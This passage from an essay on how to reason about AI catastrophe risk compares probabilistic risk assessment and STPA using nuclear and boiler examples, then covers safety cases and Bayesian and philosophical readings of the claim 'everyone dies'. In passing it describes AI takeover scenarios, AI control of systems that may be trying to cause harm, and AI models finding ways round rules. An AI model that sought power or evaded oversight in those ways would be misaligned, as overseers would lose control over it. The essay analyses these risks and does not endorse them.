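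People normally use one of these institutions to restrain another, for instance by voting for laws that limit what companies do. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to work less well as all of them come to rely on AI at the same time. Companies that earn most of the money can lobby for favourable laws, and AI systems that produce most of the news and entertainment can make the change seem natural. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this process could permanently disempower humanity, which they count as an existential catastrophe even if people survived, but they give no probability.

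States that live on oil provide some evidence for the mechanism. Governments that do not need their citizens' taxes are often less accountable to them. Norway, however, has been rich in oil for half a century and is still one of the most democratic countries in the world, probably because its democratic institutions were strong before the oil arrived. This suggests that governments tend to become less accountable as they depend less on their citizens, but that good institutions can resist this tendency, at least while their members are human. Norway's example may not carry over to AI, because oil cannot take part in politics and Norway's government still needs Norwegians to run the country.

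A slow process gives people decades to notice what is happening and respond. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that noticing will be enough, because people who object may have little influence left by the time the loss of influence is obvious. This is less likely if they object early.

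## What do safety engineers do when they cannot estimate probabilities?

American engineers were building nuclear reactors long before anyone could estimate how often one would melt down. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recounts that they relied on conservative design. They picked the worst accidents they considered credible, designed each plant to survive them with a safety margin, and added further layers of protection. Engineers call this approach deterministic. Once someone has decided which accidents are credible, a plant passes or fails without any estimate of how likely those accidents are.

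The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, wanted figures that would convince the public. It paid for the three-year, $3 million Reactor Safety Study, led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT and published in 1975. Rasmussen's team used probabilistic risk assessment, which calculates the chance of an accident from the failure rates of a system's parts.

### Event trees and fault trees

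An invented example shows how the method works. A factory burns gas to heat water in a sealed boiler, and a pump carries the hot water away. If the water stops moving while the burner is on, the boiler overheats and bursts. The factory has two safeguards, a backup pump and an automatic cut-off that turns off the burner when a thermometer reads too high.

An event tree starts with a mishap and branches each time a safeguard either works or fails. Suppose the main pump stops once every ten years, and each safeguard fails 1 time in 100 when the factory needs it. The branch on which both fail has a probability of

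0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 per year

or one burst in 100,000 years. This is a staged model like Carlsmith's, except that the figures come from records of pumps and valves.

A fault tree works backwards from a failure to its possible causes. The backup pump might fail because its motor has seized (0.5 percent), somebody left a valve shut (0.3 percent) or it has no electricity (0.2 percent). Any one of these is enough, so the probabilities add up to 1 percent. The cut-off might fail because of a faulty thermometer (0.5 percent), a stuck gas valve (0.3 percent) or, again, a lack of electricity (0.2 percent).

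If both safeguards draw their electricity from the same supply, one fault disables them together. The probability of a burst is then

0.1 × (0.002 + 0.998 × 0.008 × 0.008) = 0.0002 per year

or about one in 4,800 years, some 20 times the first estimate. Engineers call this a common cause failure. Drawing the tree has been useful even if every figure in it is wrong, because it shows the owner that a gas valve which springs shut when the electricity fails would remove most of the danger.

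### The record in nuclear power

The press release for the Reactor Safety Study said that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities. Someone living near a plant supposedly had a one in five billion chance each year of dying in a reactor accident. After heavy criticism, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over regulating reactors, asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study.

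Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, praised the method but not how Rasmussen's team had carried it out. They could not tell whether the estimated chance of a meltdown was too high or too low, but they were sure that the stated margin of error, a factor of 5, was too small. Rasmussen's team had probably allowed too little for common causes, which made reactors look safer than they were. It had also ignored operators' ability to improvise in an emergency, which had the opposite effect.

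Common causes matter so much because reactor safety depends on multiplying small probabilities. If an accident requires three independent failures, each with a chance of 1 in 100, its chance is one in a million. Engineers will also see about a hundred double failures for every accident, which gives them many chances to learn. A single cause that produces all three failures removes both the low probability and the chance to learn from double failures first.

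This had nearly happened at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama on 22 March 1975, a few months before the Reactor Safety Study came out. A fire started by human error burned through cables belonging to safety systems that were supposed to be independent. Seven of the eleven pressure relief valves in one reactor soon stopped working, and the other four failed after five and a half hours. Workers repaired them in time. A reader of the study would not have concluded that fire was an important cause of accidents.

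Rasmussen's team added a calculation of how close Browns Ferry had come to a meltdown. They assumed that the last four valves had failed at random, after five and a half hours on average, and so calculated a 63 percent chance that the valves would have failed sooner than that. The valves actually failed because the compressed air that operated them had run out. Lewis and colleagues point out that, by the same reasoning, a car that has just gone 250 miles on a tank of petrol has about a one in seven chance of going 500 on the next.

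The other weak point is the list of scenarios, because the total leaves out any accident that nobody has thought of. The reviewers considered it impossible in principle to prove that an event tree is complete. They recommended defending plants directly against each of eight things that could start common-cause failures, including fires, earthquakes, floods and tsunamis, because they did not think better arithmetic would solve the problem.

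In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable, in a statement that its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie 1979). It still told its staff to use the method to compare designs and decide which accidents mattered most. Two months later, a small coolant leak and operator mistakes led to the accident at Three Mile Island. Rasmussen's team had identified both as major contributors to risk, and the reviewers had complained that the NRC was paying too little attention to them. According to the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history by the agency's historian, the accident rescued the method, and engineers then used it to make reactors safer rather than to prove that they were already safe.

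The study's discredited estimate has also been fairly close to the record. It put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. The world's power reactors have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so the estimate implies about one meltdown. There have been five at large plants, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three reactors at Fukushima. The comparison is rough because the study covered American designs of the 1970s. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which defended the study, had argued that the estimate was most likely 12 times too high. The three meltdowns at Fukushima had a common cause, a tsunami, which was on the reviewers' list.

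Engineers can use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate the failure probability of a machine made of familiar parts to within a factor of ten or so, but an AI model has no parts with known failure rates.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, thinks the method has a more basic problem than missing data. In December 1999 NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander. The most likely explanation is that sensors on the legs produced a false signal as the legs unfolded, the software registered a landing, and it shut down the engines 40 metres above the ground. Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue in *STPA Handbook* that no component failed, because the sensors were known to produce such signals and the software did what its specification required.

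They argue that calculating a system's safety from its parts assumes that each part behaves the same way in the whole system as it does when tested alone. This was roughly true of older machines but is often false of systems full of software. Leveson's alternative, systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), treats safety as a matter of control. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) describes four steps, which can be applied to the boiler.

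1. **Losses and hazards.** The analyst decides what the owner wants to prevent, here injuries and the destruction of the factory. She then identifies hazards, the states of the system that could lead to those losses if other conditions were bad enough. The main hazard is a boiler above its safe temperature.
2. **The control structure.** She draws who or what gives commands and what information comes back. Software controls the burner and both pumps, and gets its information from the thermometer. The factory's staff can open and close a valve on the outlet pipe, and their managers set the rules for maintenance.
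3. **Unsafe control actions.** She takes each command and asks when it would be dangerous to give it, to leave it out, to give it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. Turning the burner on is dangerous when no water is moving. Turning it off is dangerous if it happens too late.
4. **Loss scenarios.** She asks why each unsafe action might happen. Why would the software leave the burner on while the boiler overheats?

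In the fourth step, she looks at the thermometer, which is on the outlet pipe, a few metres from the boiler. While water is flowing, the thermometer shows the boiler's temperature accurately. When the flow stops, the water in the pipe cools and the thermometer correctly shows the lower temperature, so the software keeps the burner on.

The cut-off is therefore useless in the emergency the factory bought it for. Its failure rate of 1 in 100 came from tests with the pump running. When both pumps fail, the rate is close to 100 percent, so the boiler will burst almost every time that happens, or about once in 1,000 years. The boiler could also burst with every part working, if someone closed the outlet valve to repair a pipe and left the burner on.

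| | Probabilistic risk assessment | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| What the analyst needs | A failure rate for each part | A description of commands and feedback |
| What she finds | The shared electricity supply | The badly placed thermometer, and probably the shared supply |
| What the owner gets | An estimate of one burst in 4,800 years | Rules, such as "no burner unless a meter shows that water is flowing" |
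| What remains unknown | Accidents nobody listed | Accidents nobody listed, and how likely any of them is |

A careful person drawing a fault tree might also have noticed the thermometer, and could add it to the tree once someone had. The advantage of STPA is that one of its questions leads the analyst to the thermometer. Leveson and Thomas, who are not neutral because Leveson invented STPA, report that in every comparison it found all the scenarios that the older methods found and many more, at lower cost.

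### Why leave likelihood out?

Leveson's main reason is that failure rates suit parts that wear out at random, while software and people don't behave that way. A program with a mistake in its specification repeats that mistake whenever the same circumstances recur. People's actions depend on what their instruments show. A lecture published by AVIATE (2024), a research centre at the University of Illinois, lists software, new technology and new designs among the things probabilistic risk assessment doesn't work for.

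One of the handbook's examples is an airliner's lithium-ion batteries, whose manufacturer had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours. In 2013, two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. If the aircraft had flown 50,000 hours by then (an invented but generous figure), the chance of two such failures under that calculation would be about 1 in 80,000, so it is far more likely that the calculation was wrong.

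We can still assign a probability to the boiler's staff closing the valve at the wrong moment. Leveson's argument is better as a claim about what designers need to know. Moving the thermometer costs very little, so the boiler's owner would be foolish to pay first for a study of how often the valve is closed.

The objection to STPA is that most owners cannot fix everything. An analysis of a large system may produce hundreds of scenarios, and without likelihoods the owner has no reason to deal with one before another of equal severity. Suppose staff close the valve once a year and forget the burner one time in a hundred. The boiler would then burst from this cause about once a century, and the owner should deal with it first. If they forget one time in a million, he can leave it until last, but an STPA analysis would describe both cases the same way.

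Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) make this objection about AI in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, arguing that real trade-offs require estimates as well as scenarios, and that estimates made without scenarios leave out much of the risk. Ranking risks takes less knowledge than estimating them, which partly answers the objection. If all the figures for a plant are ten times too low, their order is still correct, which is why the NRC kept using the study for comparisons after it had stopped relying on the total. But this works only if the errors are similar across scenarios, and there is no reason to expect that when comparing the theft of an AI model with a takeover by one.

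### Trying the methods on AI

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) is probably the closest anyone has come to treating advanced AI as Leveson would. Mylius took the scenario from a published safety argument about AI control, which means preventing an AI system from causing harm even if it is trying to. He listed the unsafe control actions in that scenario and looked for what could cause them. He found that the method can identify causes that a less structured analysis may miss, and he recommends it as a check on the tests and capability thresholds that AI companies already use. The study covered one scenario on paper, so it shows that the method can be applied to AI but not how many real accidents it would prevent.

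*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) takes the other approach. Its framework starts from what a system can do and traces how that could lead to harm in society. Because there is so little data, assessors place each scenario in a broad band of likelihood and a band of severity, instead of giving exact probabilities. Touzet and colleagues quote its suggested formula:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse)

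This is another staged model. Its probability bands avoid the false precision of decimals, but they don't account for failures with a common cause or for scenarios the model omits. The framework must also handle systems that, unlike pumps, adapt to new situations and have workings that are hard to inspect.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* found that researchers studying catastrophic AI risk still mostly express uncertainty by describing several scenarios, and rarely assign them probabilities. As an early exception to the use of scenarios, Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum published a fault tree in 2017 showing which combinations of events could lead to a catastrophe caused by superintelligence, but they left the probabilities blank.

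Touzet and colleagues studied nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five fields combine the two kinds of reasoning. An airliner, for example, must be able to climb after losing an engine at the worst moment of take-off, however rarely that happens, and its makers must also estimate the likelihood of many other hazards. Banks rely on probabilities but must also pass stress tests that assume a severe recession.

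The American navy's SUBSAFE programme, which exists to keep submarines watertight and able to recover from flooding, is at the deterministic extreme. To certify a submarine, engineers have to present evidence from observations, measurements or tests that somebody else can verify. A calculated probability doesn't count, and even good work can't be certified without this evidence, no matter who did it. The navy set up the programme after the USS *Thresher* sank in 1963. It has lost one submarine at sea since then, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which was not fully certified.

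Submarine engineers use probabilities for new technology, such as lithium-ion batteries, because they have no record of tests. This is almost the reverse of Leveson's advice, but the two conflict less than they seem to, because the engineers use these estimates to improve a design, not to prove that it is safe.

Touzet and colleagues want the same mixture for AI, with deterministic proof of safety for the worst risks. They say the probability of some harms must be zero, which no engineering method can achieve. Meeting the rule about engines shows only that an aircraft can survive one particular emergency, and a mathematical proof about a program holds only if its assumptions are true. Their explanation of why AI cannot currently meet even the ordinary deterministic standard is more convincing. Nobody can list every credible accident for a system that people use for almost everything, AI models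 find ways round rules, and nobody can safely test what happens when people lose control of a powerful one. Developers also have no blueprint of how a model works, because they train it instead of designing its parts. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI whose safety people can verify.

### Who has to prove what?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The developer writes it and so bears the burden of proof. By 2025, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun to include safety cases in their policies.

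Leveson distrusts safety cases because people whose job is to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She would rather ask them to show that it is unsafe. Britain's Royal Air Force had a safety case for its Nimrod aircraft when one caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official inquiry found that the people who wrote the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

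It is also very hard to write a convincing safety case for something new. If the argument rests on ten independent claims and has to show that the risk of catastrophe is below one in a million, the chance that each claim is wrong must be less than about one in ten million. Ord and his colleagues found that scientific arguments are rarely that reliable.

When the risk is poorly understood, what happens can depend on who bears the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor would put it on the government that wants to restrict AI, so development would continue, whereas a rule like SUBSAFE's would put it on the developer and development would stop. Neither rule depends on anybody's P(doom). For example, a regulator who allows only risks below one in a million can refuse permission without deciding whether the true risk is 1 percent or 99 percent.

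### "Not shown to be safe" and "will fail"

For the same reason, we can infer little from a refusal about how likely a disaster is. Browns Ferry broke the rules for keeping its safety cables apart, and an inspector who had noticed would have been right to shut it down. But the inspector would have been wrong to predict a meltdown, and none happened.

Bayes' rule shows when the lack of a safety case is evidence of danger. Suppose an aviation regulator thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a new airliner has a fatal flaw. Flawed designs fail certification 98 percent of the time and sound ones 5 percent of the time. If this airliner fails, the likelihood ratio is 19.6, and the regulator should raise her estimate to 89 percent. Failure is strong evidence of a flaw here because makers of sound airliners can nearly always prove that their designs are sound.

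Now suppose she gives superintelligence built with present methods a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Nobody understands these systems well, so she expects developers to fail to produce an adequate safety case 99 percent of the time if the system is dangerous and 90 percent of the time if it is not. Failure is then only 1.1 times as likely for a dangerous system as for a harmless one, so it raises her estimate from 30 to 32 percent. For failure to make her 95 percent sure of catastrophe, developers would have to produce an adequate safety case for a harmless superintelligence about 98 percent of the time, which is less likely the less anyone understands these systems.

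The figures are invented, but the direction of the effect is real. Yudkowsky's complaint that AI companies work like alchemists is an excellent reason to refuse them permission, and a hazard analyst could accept all of it. It is a much weaker reason to predict that everyone will die, because people who don't understand a machine also can't be sure how it will go wrong. To justify that prediction, Yudkowsky and Soares also need their claim that almost any goals training might produce would be fatal, which hazard analysis cannot establish.

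## Can someone say "everyone will die" and still think in probabilities?

Yudkowsky and Soares state their prediction in the title of their book, with no qualifier or percentage. Bentham's Bulldog complained in his review that the book does not justify such extreme pessimism. Max Harms, who attacked the review's five-stage calculation, also rejects this complaint. In *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, he argues that the book's thesis is "if anyone builds ASI with modern methods, everyone will die". He calls this an object-level claim because it is about AI, and he treats how sure a reader should be of it as a separate question. He denies that Yudkowsky and Soares tell readers in the book to be more than 90 percent sure.

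He even thinks that a non-expert who finishes the book as pessimistic as its authors has made a mistake. He says no single book, especially one this short and introductory, should make anyone extremely confident of a controversial claim they cannot quickly check. He attributes the authors' pessimism, and his own, to many years of looking for solutions without finding any.

A failed search is strong evidence that there is nothing to find only if it had a good chance of succeeding. Suppose that if the alignment problem is solvable in time, MIRI's researchers had a 30 percent chance of finding a solution by now. Their failure then multiplies the odds that it is not solvable in time by 1/0.7, or about 1.4. Raising a credence from 50 to 95 percent requires multiplying the odds by 19, so they would have needed about a 95 percent chance of success, which is a lot to expect of a small organisation.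 The researchers may have learned other things from their years of work, but as Harms says, outsiders like Bentham's Bulldog know almost nothing about those experiences. For the same reason, outsiders can't learn much from the confidence the researchers gained from them.

But people who assert something normally want others to believe it. Barnett and colleagues expected a book with this title to be full of evidence, and Reason's reviewer wanted extraordinary evidence for an extraordinary claim. One of Harms's readers asked why the book had that title if it wasn't meant to convince people that the title was true. Harms replied that he saw its purpose as making people take the danger seriously. A comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, apparently by the philosopher William MacAskill, interprets the book differently. His opponent had argued that nobody could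 be more than 90 percent sure that a race to superintelligence would end well, which leaves at least a 10 percent chance of ruin. The commenter answered that the book does not argue for a 10 percent chance of ruin.

Harms thinks it is fair to call Yudkowsky overconfident, but is right that showing this does not refute him, because whether superintelligence would kill everyone does not depend on how sure Yudkowsky is. But this is an unconvincing defence of the book. Yudkowsky and Soares call their prediction an easy call and deny that they are exaggerating, so readers who take them at their word will end up much more confident than Harms thinks is justified.

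Harms also calls it "insane" to criticise an idea because the evidence for it is inconclusive. A reader replied that if an expert writes a book of the best arguments for a claim and none of them is convincing, that counts against the claim. Harms agrees only when the claim, if true, would probably have convincing evidence. Bayes' rule supports him. Suppose a reader starts at 50 percent, and thinks the best book for a claim like this would convince her 60 percent of the time if the claim were true and 10 percent of the time if it were false. If the book doesn't convince her, her credence should fall to 31 percent. If she lowers the 60 percent figure to 20 percent, her credence should fall only to 47 percent. Harms can therefore treat an unconvincing book as weak evidence against the claim, provided he grants that the claim would be hard to demonstrate even if it were true.

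They also disagree about who is overconfident. Harms says the authors are arguably less confident than Bentham's Bulldog, who puts the risk at 2.6 percent. But Harms also guesses that Yudkowsky is about 99 percent sure of catastrophe if someone builds a strong superintelligence without a breakthrough in alignment. Those odds of 99 to 1 are more confident than the roughly 37 to 1 that Bentham's Bulldog gives for survival. Another reader pointed out that people also call a forecast overconfident when it is far from any sensible starting point. A 55 percent chance is close to even, but someone who gave an obscure blogger that chance of winning the 2028 presidential election would be wildly overconfident.

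### Belief and the lottery

A person can think in probabilities and still believe some things outright. The simplest account of how the two fit together is the Lockean thesis, that believing a claim means having a credence in it above some threshold. The philosopher Richard Foley named the thesis after John Locke. If the threshold is 95 percent, someone who is 96 percent sure of the title's claim believes it, and someone who is 90 percent sure does not.

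In 1961 Henry Kyburg published a paradox that challenges this account. In a fair lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99 percent chance of losing, so a person with a threshold of 95 percent believes that ticket 1 will lose, that ticket 2 will lose, and so on. If she can combine her beliefs, she believes that all 100 tickets will lose, but she also knows that one of them will win. The same contradiction arises for any threshold t below 100 percent if the lottery has more than 1/(1 − t) tickets. A threshold of 99.5 percent, for example, fails with 201 tickets.

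Defenders of the Lockean thesis usually reply that believing each of several claims does not always justify believing them all together. This makes it harder to argue for catastrophe without numbers. Suppose someone gives each of Yudkowsky and Soares's three premises a credence of 96 percent, given the premises before it. By the 95 percent standard she believes each premise, but her credence that all three are true is only 88 percent, so she should not believe the conclusion. She could easily miss this if she worked through the premises without writing down any numbers.

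The philosopher Daniel Greco, in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Probability 1*, defends the stricter view that believing something outright means giving it a credence of 100 percent. He starts from the idea that human minds are too limited to consider every possibility. We use beliefs to rule most of them out and divide our credence among the few that remain. A man who hears a forecast of a 40 percent chance of rain uses that number to decide whether to take an umbrella, without considering whether the forecaster is lying. This view avoids the lottery paradox, because a credence of 99 percent doesn't count as belief.

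A Bayesian can never revise a credence of 100 percent, because the odds are infinite and stay infinite when multiplied by any likelihood ratio above zero. Greco answers this problem by saying that people rule out different possibilities on different occasions, so their credences change as they start to take more possibilities seriously. Yudkowsky would need an answer like this. Harms reports that he often says things like "maybe a miracle could happen", so he is not at 100 percent. On Greco's view, he believes the title outright only while he is ignoring miracles. That isn't irrational, as long as he stops ignoring them when somebody asks how sure he is.

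### What may a person assert?

Greco lists four ways of making a claim, each more confident-sounding than the last: "more likely than not", "very probably", "with at least 99 percent probability", and the bare claim with no qualification. On this scale, the title expresses more confidence than "we are 99 percent sure" would.

Asserting something flatly takes more than a high probability that it is true. Suppose a lottery with a million tickets has taken place but nobody has announced the result. It would be wrong to tell a woman flatly that her ticket has lost, although the chance that it has is 99.9999 percent. But a friend who has read in a newspaper that her football team lost last night can tell her that flatly, even if newspapers misprint one result in 10,000, which would make the friend's claim about a hundred times more likely to be wrong than the one about the ticket. Timothy Williamson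 and other philosophers explain this by a rule that people should assert only what they know. The friend knows that the team lost, but someone who has only calculated the odds does not know that the ticket did.

This rule does little to settle whether the title's claim is justified. Nobody can know something false, so anyone who rejects the claim will also say that Yudkowsky and Soares had no right to assert it, and anyone who accepts it may say that they did. It is more useful to ask whether their evidence is more like the newspaper or the odds. If the newspaper is wrong, somebody must have made a mistake, but a ticket can win against the odds by luck alone.

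The argument from counting possible goals is like judging a lottery ticket by its odds. If training picked a superintelligence's goals at random, and one goal in a million left room for humans, survival would be like winning the lottery. That would justify saying that everyone will "almost certainly" die, but perhaps not that "everyone dies". An account of how training produces fatal goals would be more like reading in the newspaper that the ticket lost, because survival would then mean that something in the account was wrong. Ice in hot water doesn't fit this distinction easily, because its melting is also a matter of odds, yet everybody says flatly that it will melt. Presumably people treat odds that extreme as certainty, but nobody claims such odds for AI.

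People can also assert a probability. Buchanan and Dogramaci (2024), in *Belief about Probability*, argue that a credence simply is a belief about how likely something is on the evidence. In their example, a fair coin toss decides whether the next coin will have two heads or two tails. After the first toss, the next coin is certain to land one way, but for a person who hasn't seen the result, the probability of heads is still one half, and she can say so without qualification. Similarly, it may already be settled whether present methods would produce a deadly superintelligence, but someone who doesn't know could still assert that the chance is 30 percent or 95 percent.

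Buchanan and Dogramaci think that people should judge such assertions by their own evidence. If a reader's evidence makes catastrophe 20 percent likely, she should call an author's 95 percent wrong, even if it was reasonable given what the author knew. This gives her a reply to Harms, who says that critics cannot judge the authors' confidence without knowing their experiences. She can reject the number without calling anyone irrational. But if she learns that the authors know something relevant that she doesn't, she should take that into account.

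Flat assertion can also steer a conversation. Greco draws on a view that to assert something is to propose that everyone take it for granted from then on. If one person says that it will rain this afternoon and nobody objects, they can move on to what to do indoors. Someone who says "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" is likewise trying to move the discussion to how to stop people from building it. Clymer and Christiano reject the proposal because they want to keep discussing whether people might survive.

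In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares urges people to say what they believe about the dangers of AI "loudly and often". He argues that listeners take a concern less seriously if the speaker seems ashamed of it. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes a wider disagreement about tactics. MIRI thinks the public is tired of carefully hedged messages and might respond to a clear one, while people who favour gradual measures think a moderate tone keeps them on good terms with governments, universities and companies. Both groups say what they believe, and each also thinks its own message is more persuasive. Soares's advice is compatible with giving probabilities, because someone who believes there is a 30 percent chance that everyone will die can follow it by saying so.

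### Accepting a claim for a purpose

People can also use a claim as a premise without believing it. The philosopher Michael Bratman called this acceptance. In *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, Lennertz (2025) gives the example of someone working out where a water balloon will land. She accepts Newton's laws for this purpose, although she thinks that Einstein's theory, or one that nobody has found yet, is true. In another example, Zelda, who has complicated views about tipping, keeps recalculating the tip on a restaurant bill and getting either $45 or $55. Her parking meter is about to run out, so she accepts $50, which she is sure is wrong, and asks each of the five diners for $10.

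Bratman contrasted acceptance with belief. A person's beliefs aim at the truth, stay the same from one situation to another, and ought to be consistent with each other. She usually cannot choose what she believes, but she can choose what to accept, partly for practical reasons, and can accept something in one situation that she rejects in another.

An official drafting a treaty against superintelligence could therefore accept the title as a premise while giving it a credence of only 20 percent. Lennertz quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who says it makes sense to accept something false when doing so makes a question much easier without significantly changing the answer. A credence of 20 percent may well lead to the same decision as 99 percent about whether to let a company build superintelligence next year, but it may lead to a different decision about whether to fund research that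 would make present methods a little safer. If the title is true, that research will save nobody unless it leads to different methods, but at 20 percent it could be well worth the money.

Bentham's Bulldog similarly fears that people who accept the book's message will think everything except a ban is futile. Harms replies that he does alignment research at MIRI every day, and that MIRI hopes a ban would give such research time to catch up. His reply is consistent with the book's title, which is about present methods, but it doesn't help someone decide how much to spend on improving those methods.

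Acceptance can also help a reader who cannot tell whether the argument for doom is sound. In Lennertz's main example, the post office has delivered Amy's parcel if and only if the largest known prime number, 2 to the power of 82,589,933 minus 1, ends in a 1 or a 3. Amy knows this, so in one sense the probability of delivery is either 0 or 100 percent. But she hasn't done the calculation and knows only that the last digit is 1, 3, 7 or 9. She accepts 50 percent and uses it to decide whether to ask a neighbour to look for the parcel. A reader could act on a middling probability of catastrophe in the same way, without claiming that it is the correct one. The reader should drop that figure if somebody shows her whether the argument is sound. Somebody could easily show Amy her answer, because the last digits of the powers of 2 repeat every four steps, so the prime can be shown to end in a 1.

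Yudkowsky and Soares cannot defend their title as something they merely accept, because they say they mean it. People who do merely accept a claim should say so, unless their listeners already know. Everyone in a courtroom, for example, knows that a barrister who calls her client innocent is doing her job.

### The word "if"

The title is a conditional claim, and the usual measure of confidence in such a claim is a conditional probability. If a die lands on an even number, the chance that it is a six is 1 in 3, because six is one of the three even numbers on the die. For AI, the corresponding number is the probability that everyone dies given that somebody builds superintelligence with present methods.

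Suppose a woman puts that number at 95 percent, and gives a 60 percent chance to somebody building superintelligence this way. Then

0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57

so this route contributes 57 percentage points to her P(doom). The remaining 40 percent of cases need an estimate of their own. If she gives catastrophe a 5 percent chance in those, her total is 59 percent.

The woman is nearly certain of the title's conditional claim, but she should not say "everyone will die", because her 59 percent supports only "more likely than not" on Greco's scale. Harms describes MIRI's message as conditional doom but "also conditional hope", and he objects when people say their P(doom) is low because humanity might stop. If she came to expect a worldwide ban and cut her 60 percent to 5 percent, this route would add less than 5 points to her P(doom), but she would agree with the title as much as before.

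In elementary logic, by contrast, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false or B is true. By that rule, someone could be sure of the title for the wrong reason. Suppose someone thinks superintelligence would have only a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, but is 99 percent sure that nobody will ever build it. That person would have to be 99.1 percent confident in the title, which cannot be what Yudkowsky and Soares want from their readers.

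The philosopher David Lewis proved in 1976 that, apart from trivial cases, no statement has a probability that always equals the conditional probability. Suppose "if the die landed on an even number, it landed on six" were such a statement. Anyone who learnt that the die had landed on six would have to give the statement 100 percent, and anyone who learnt that it had not would have to give it 0. Before anybody looked, its probability would therefore have to equal the chance of a six, which is 1 in 6. But the conditional probability of a six, given an even number, is 1 in 3.

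Some philosophers conclude that people who say "if A, B" are expressing a high credence in B given A, not stating a fact. If they are right, Harms's defence fails for this particular title. He separates the claim from the speaker's confidence in it, but asserting the title would itself express near-certainty.

Harms could answer that the title is like a warning on a bottle of cyanide. "If anyone drinks this, they will die" is true even if nobody ever opens the bottle, because of what cyanide does to the body. Read this way, the title is a claim about what present methods would produce, and it is already true or false. This reading suits the book and preserves his distinction. But we can be confident about cyanide because toxicologists have studied poisoning, and nobody has studied a superintelligence.

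### Roughly true models

Richard Ngo thinks a P(doom) of 90 percent is a much stronger prediction than one of 10 percent, but he also has a more basic objection to this way of thinking. Bayesians attach credences to propositions, each of which is either true or false. Ngo would rather reason with models, which he thinks can be true to a degree. For example, "the Earth is a sphere" is mostly true, and it is exactly true that every point on the surface of a sphere is equally far from its centre. Together they imply that every point on the Earth's surface is equally far from its centre, which is absurd because it would mean there were no mountains. Ngo concludes that it is better to ask how close the spherical model as a whole is to the truth, and what it is good for. It works well in astronomy but is useless for deciding where to ski.

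In one of Ngo's examples, a friend says that humanity will be extinct in 100 years. Does that include a future in which people have altered their genes so much that they are a different species, have uploaded their minds to computers, or are all frozen and waiting to be revived? Ngo says that if the friend has never thought about these cases, there may be no fact about what he meant.

Ngo accepts Bayesian reasoning as a special case that works when people already have all the relevant models, exactly one of them is true, and they only have to choose between them. He thinks that most of science consists of building the models. For example, physicists have long tried to reconcile quantum theory with gravity, and Ngo says they would have found the answer long ago if each new PhD in the field had supplied just a single bit of information towards it. He concludes that nobody should be very confident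 about superintelligence, because nobody has a sophisticated model of it.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, agrees that people should think in large models but sees no need to give up Bayesian reasoning. If someone says that a shop is 500 metres away, the useful question is how many metres off she might be, not how true her statement is. He would treat the meaning of "extinct" as another unknown and assign probabilities to its possible meanings. Mathematically, a Bayesian can remain somewhat uncertain about the meaning even when she knows every physical fact about the speaker.

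Ngo later answered that vagueness and uncertainty are different. If Wentworth gives "the Earth is a sphere" a probability of 80 to 90 percent because the word "sphere" is vague, he must give the same probability to the Earth having no mountains, which follows from the definition of a sphere but is plainly false.

Abram Demski, who has worked at MIRI, defended degrees of truth as a step in the right direction. Nobody can say exactly how little hair makes a man bald, but if Jeff counts as bald and Sid has less hair, Sid must count as bald too. Demski pictures truth as a scale with a cut-off that people move depending on the conversation. His main reason comes from logic. "This sentence is false" cannot be true or false without contradiction, but it can be half true, and other paradoxes need the rest of the range between 0 and 1. This gives logicians a reason to want degrees of truth, but it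 has little bearing on forecasts about AI.

Defining the words is usually enough for a forecast. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 70 percent chance that "everyone dies" means the end of biological humans, and a 30 percent chance that it means the end of uploaded minds as well. If she gives the first outcome a probability of 60 percent and the second 40 percent, Wentworth's method gives 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 54 percent, but it would be easier to ask the speaker which outcome he means.

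Ngo's point about models is harder to answer, but a model can be close to the truth overall and still be wrong about a particular question. Yudkowsky and Soares could be right that training gives AI goals nobody chose and that AI will seek power, but wrong that nobody would survive. If we called their model mostly true, we still wouldn't know which of its predictions to trust or have a probability for them, and Ngo admits that he cannot yet define degrees of truth. So anyone who has to act on the model still needs to estimate how likely it is to be right about extinction.

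### What a listener needs to know

People often state what a model predicts without giving a probability. When an engineer says a bridge will collapse under 400 tonnes, nobody asks for a percentage, because engineers have tested such models on many bridges. No model of superintelligence has such a record, so a listener can't infer a speaker's probability of catastrophe from the statement "my best model predicts that everyone dies". Two people could both honestly say this, although one is 97 percent sure their model is right and the other is only 40 percent sure but has found nothing better. If both think catastrophe has a 10 percent chance even if their model is wrong, their overall probabilities are about 97 and 46 percent.

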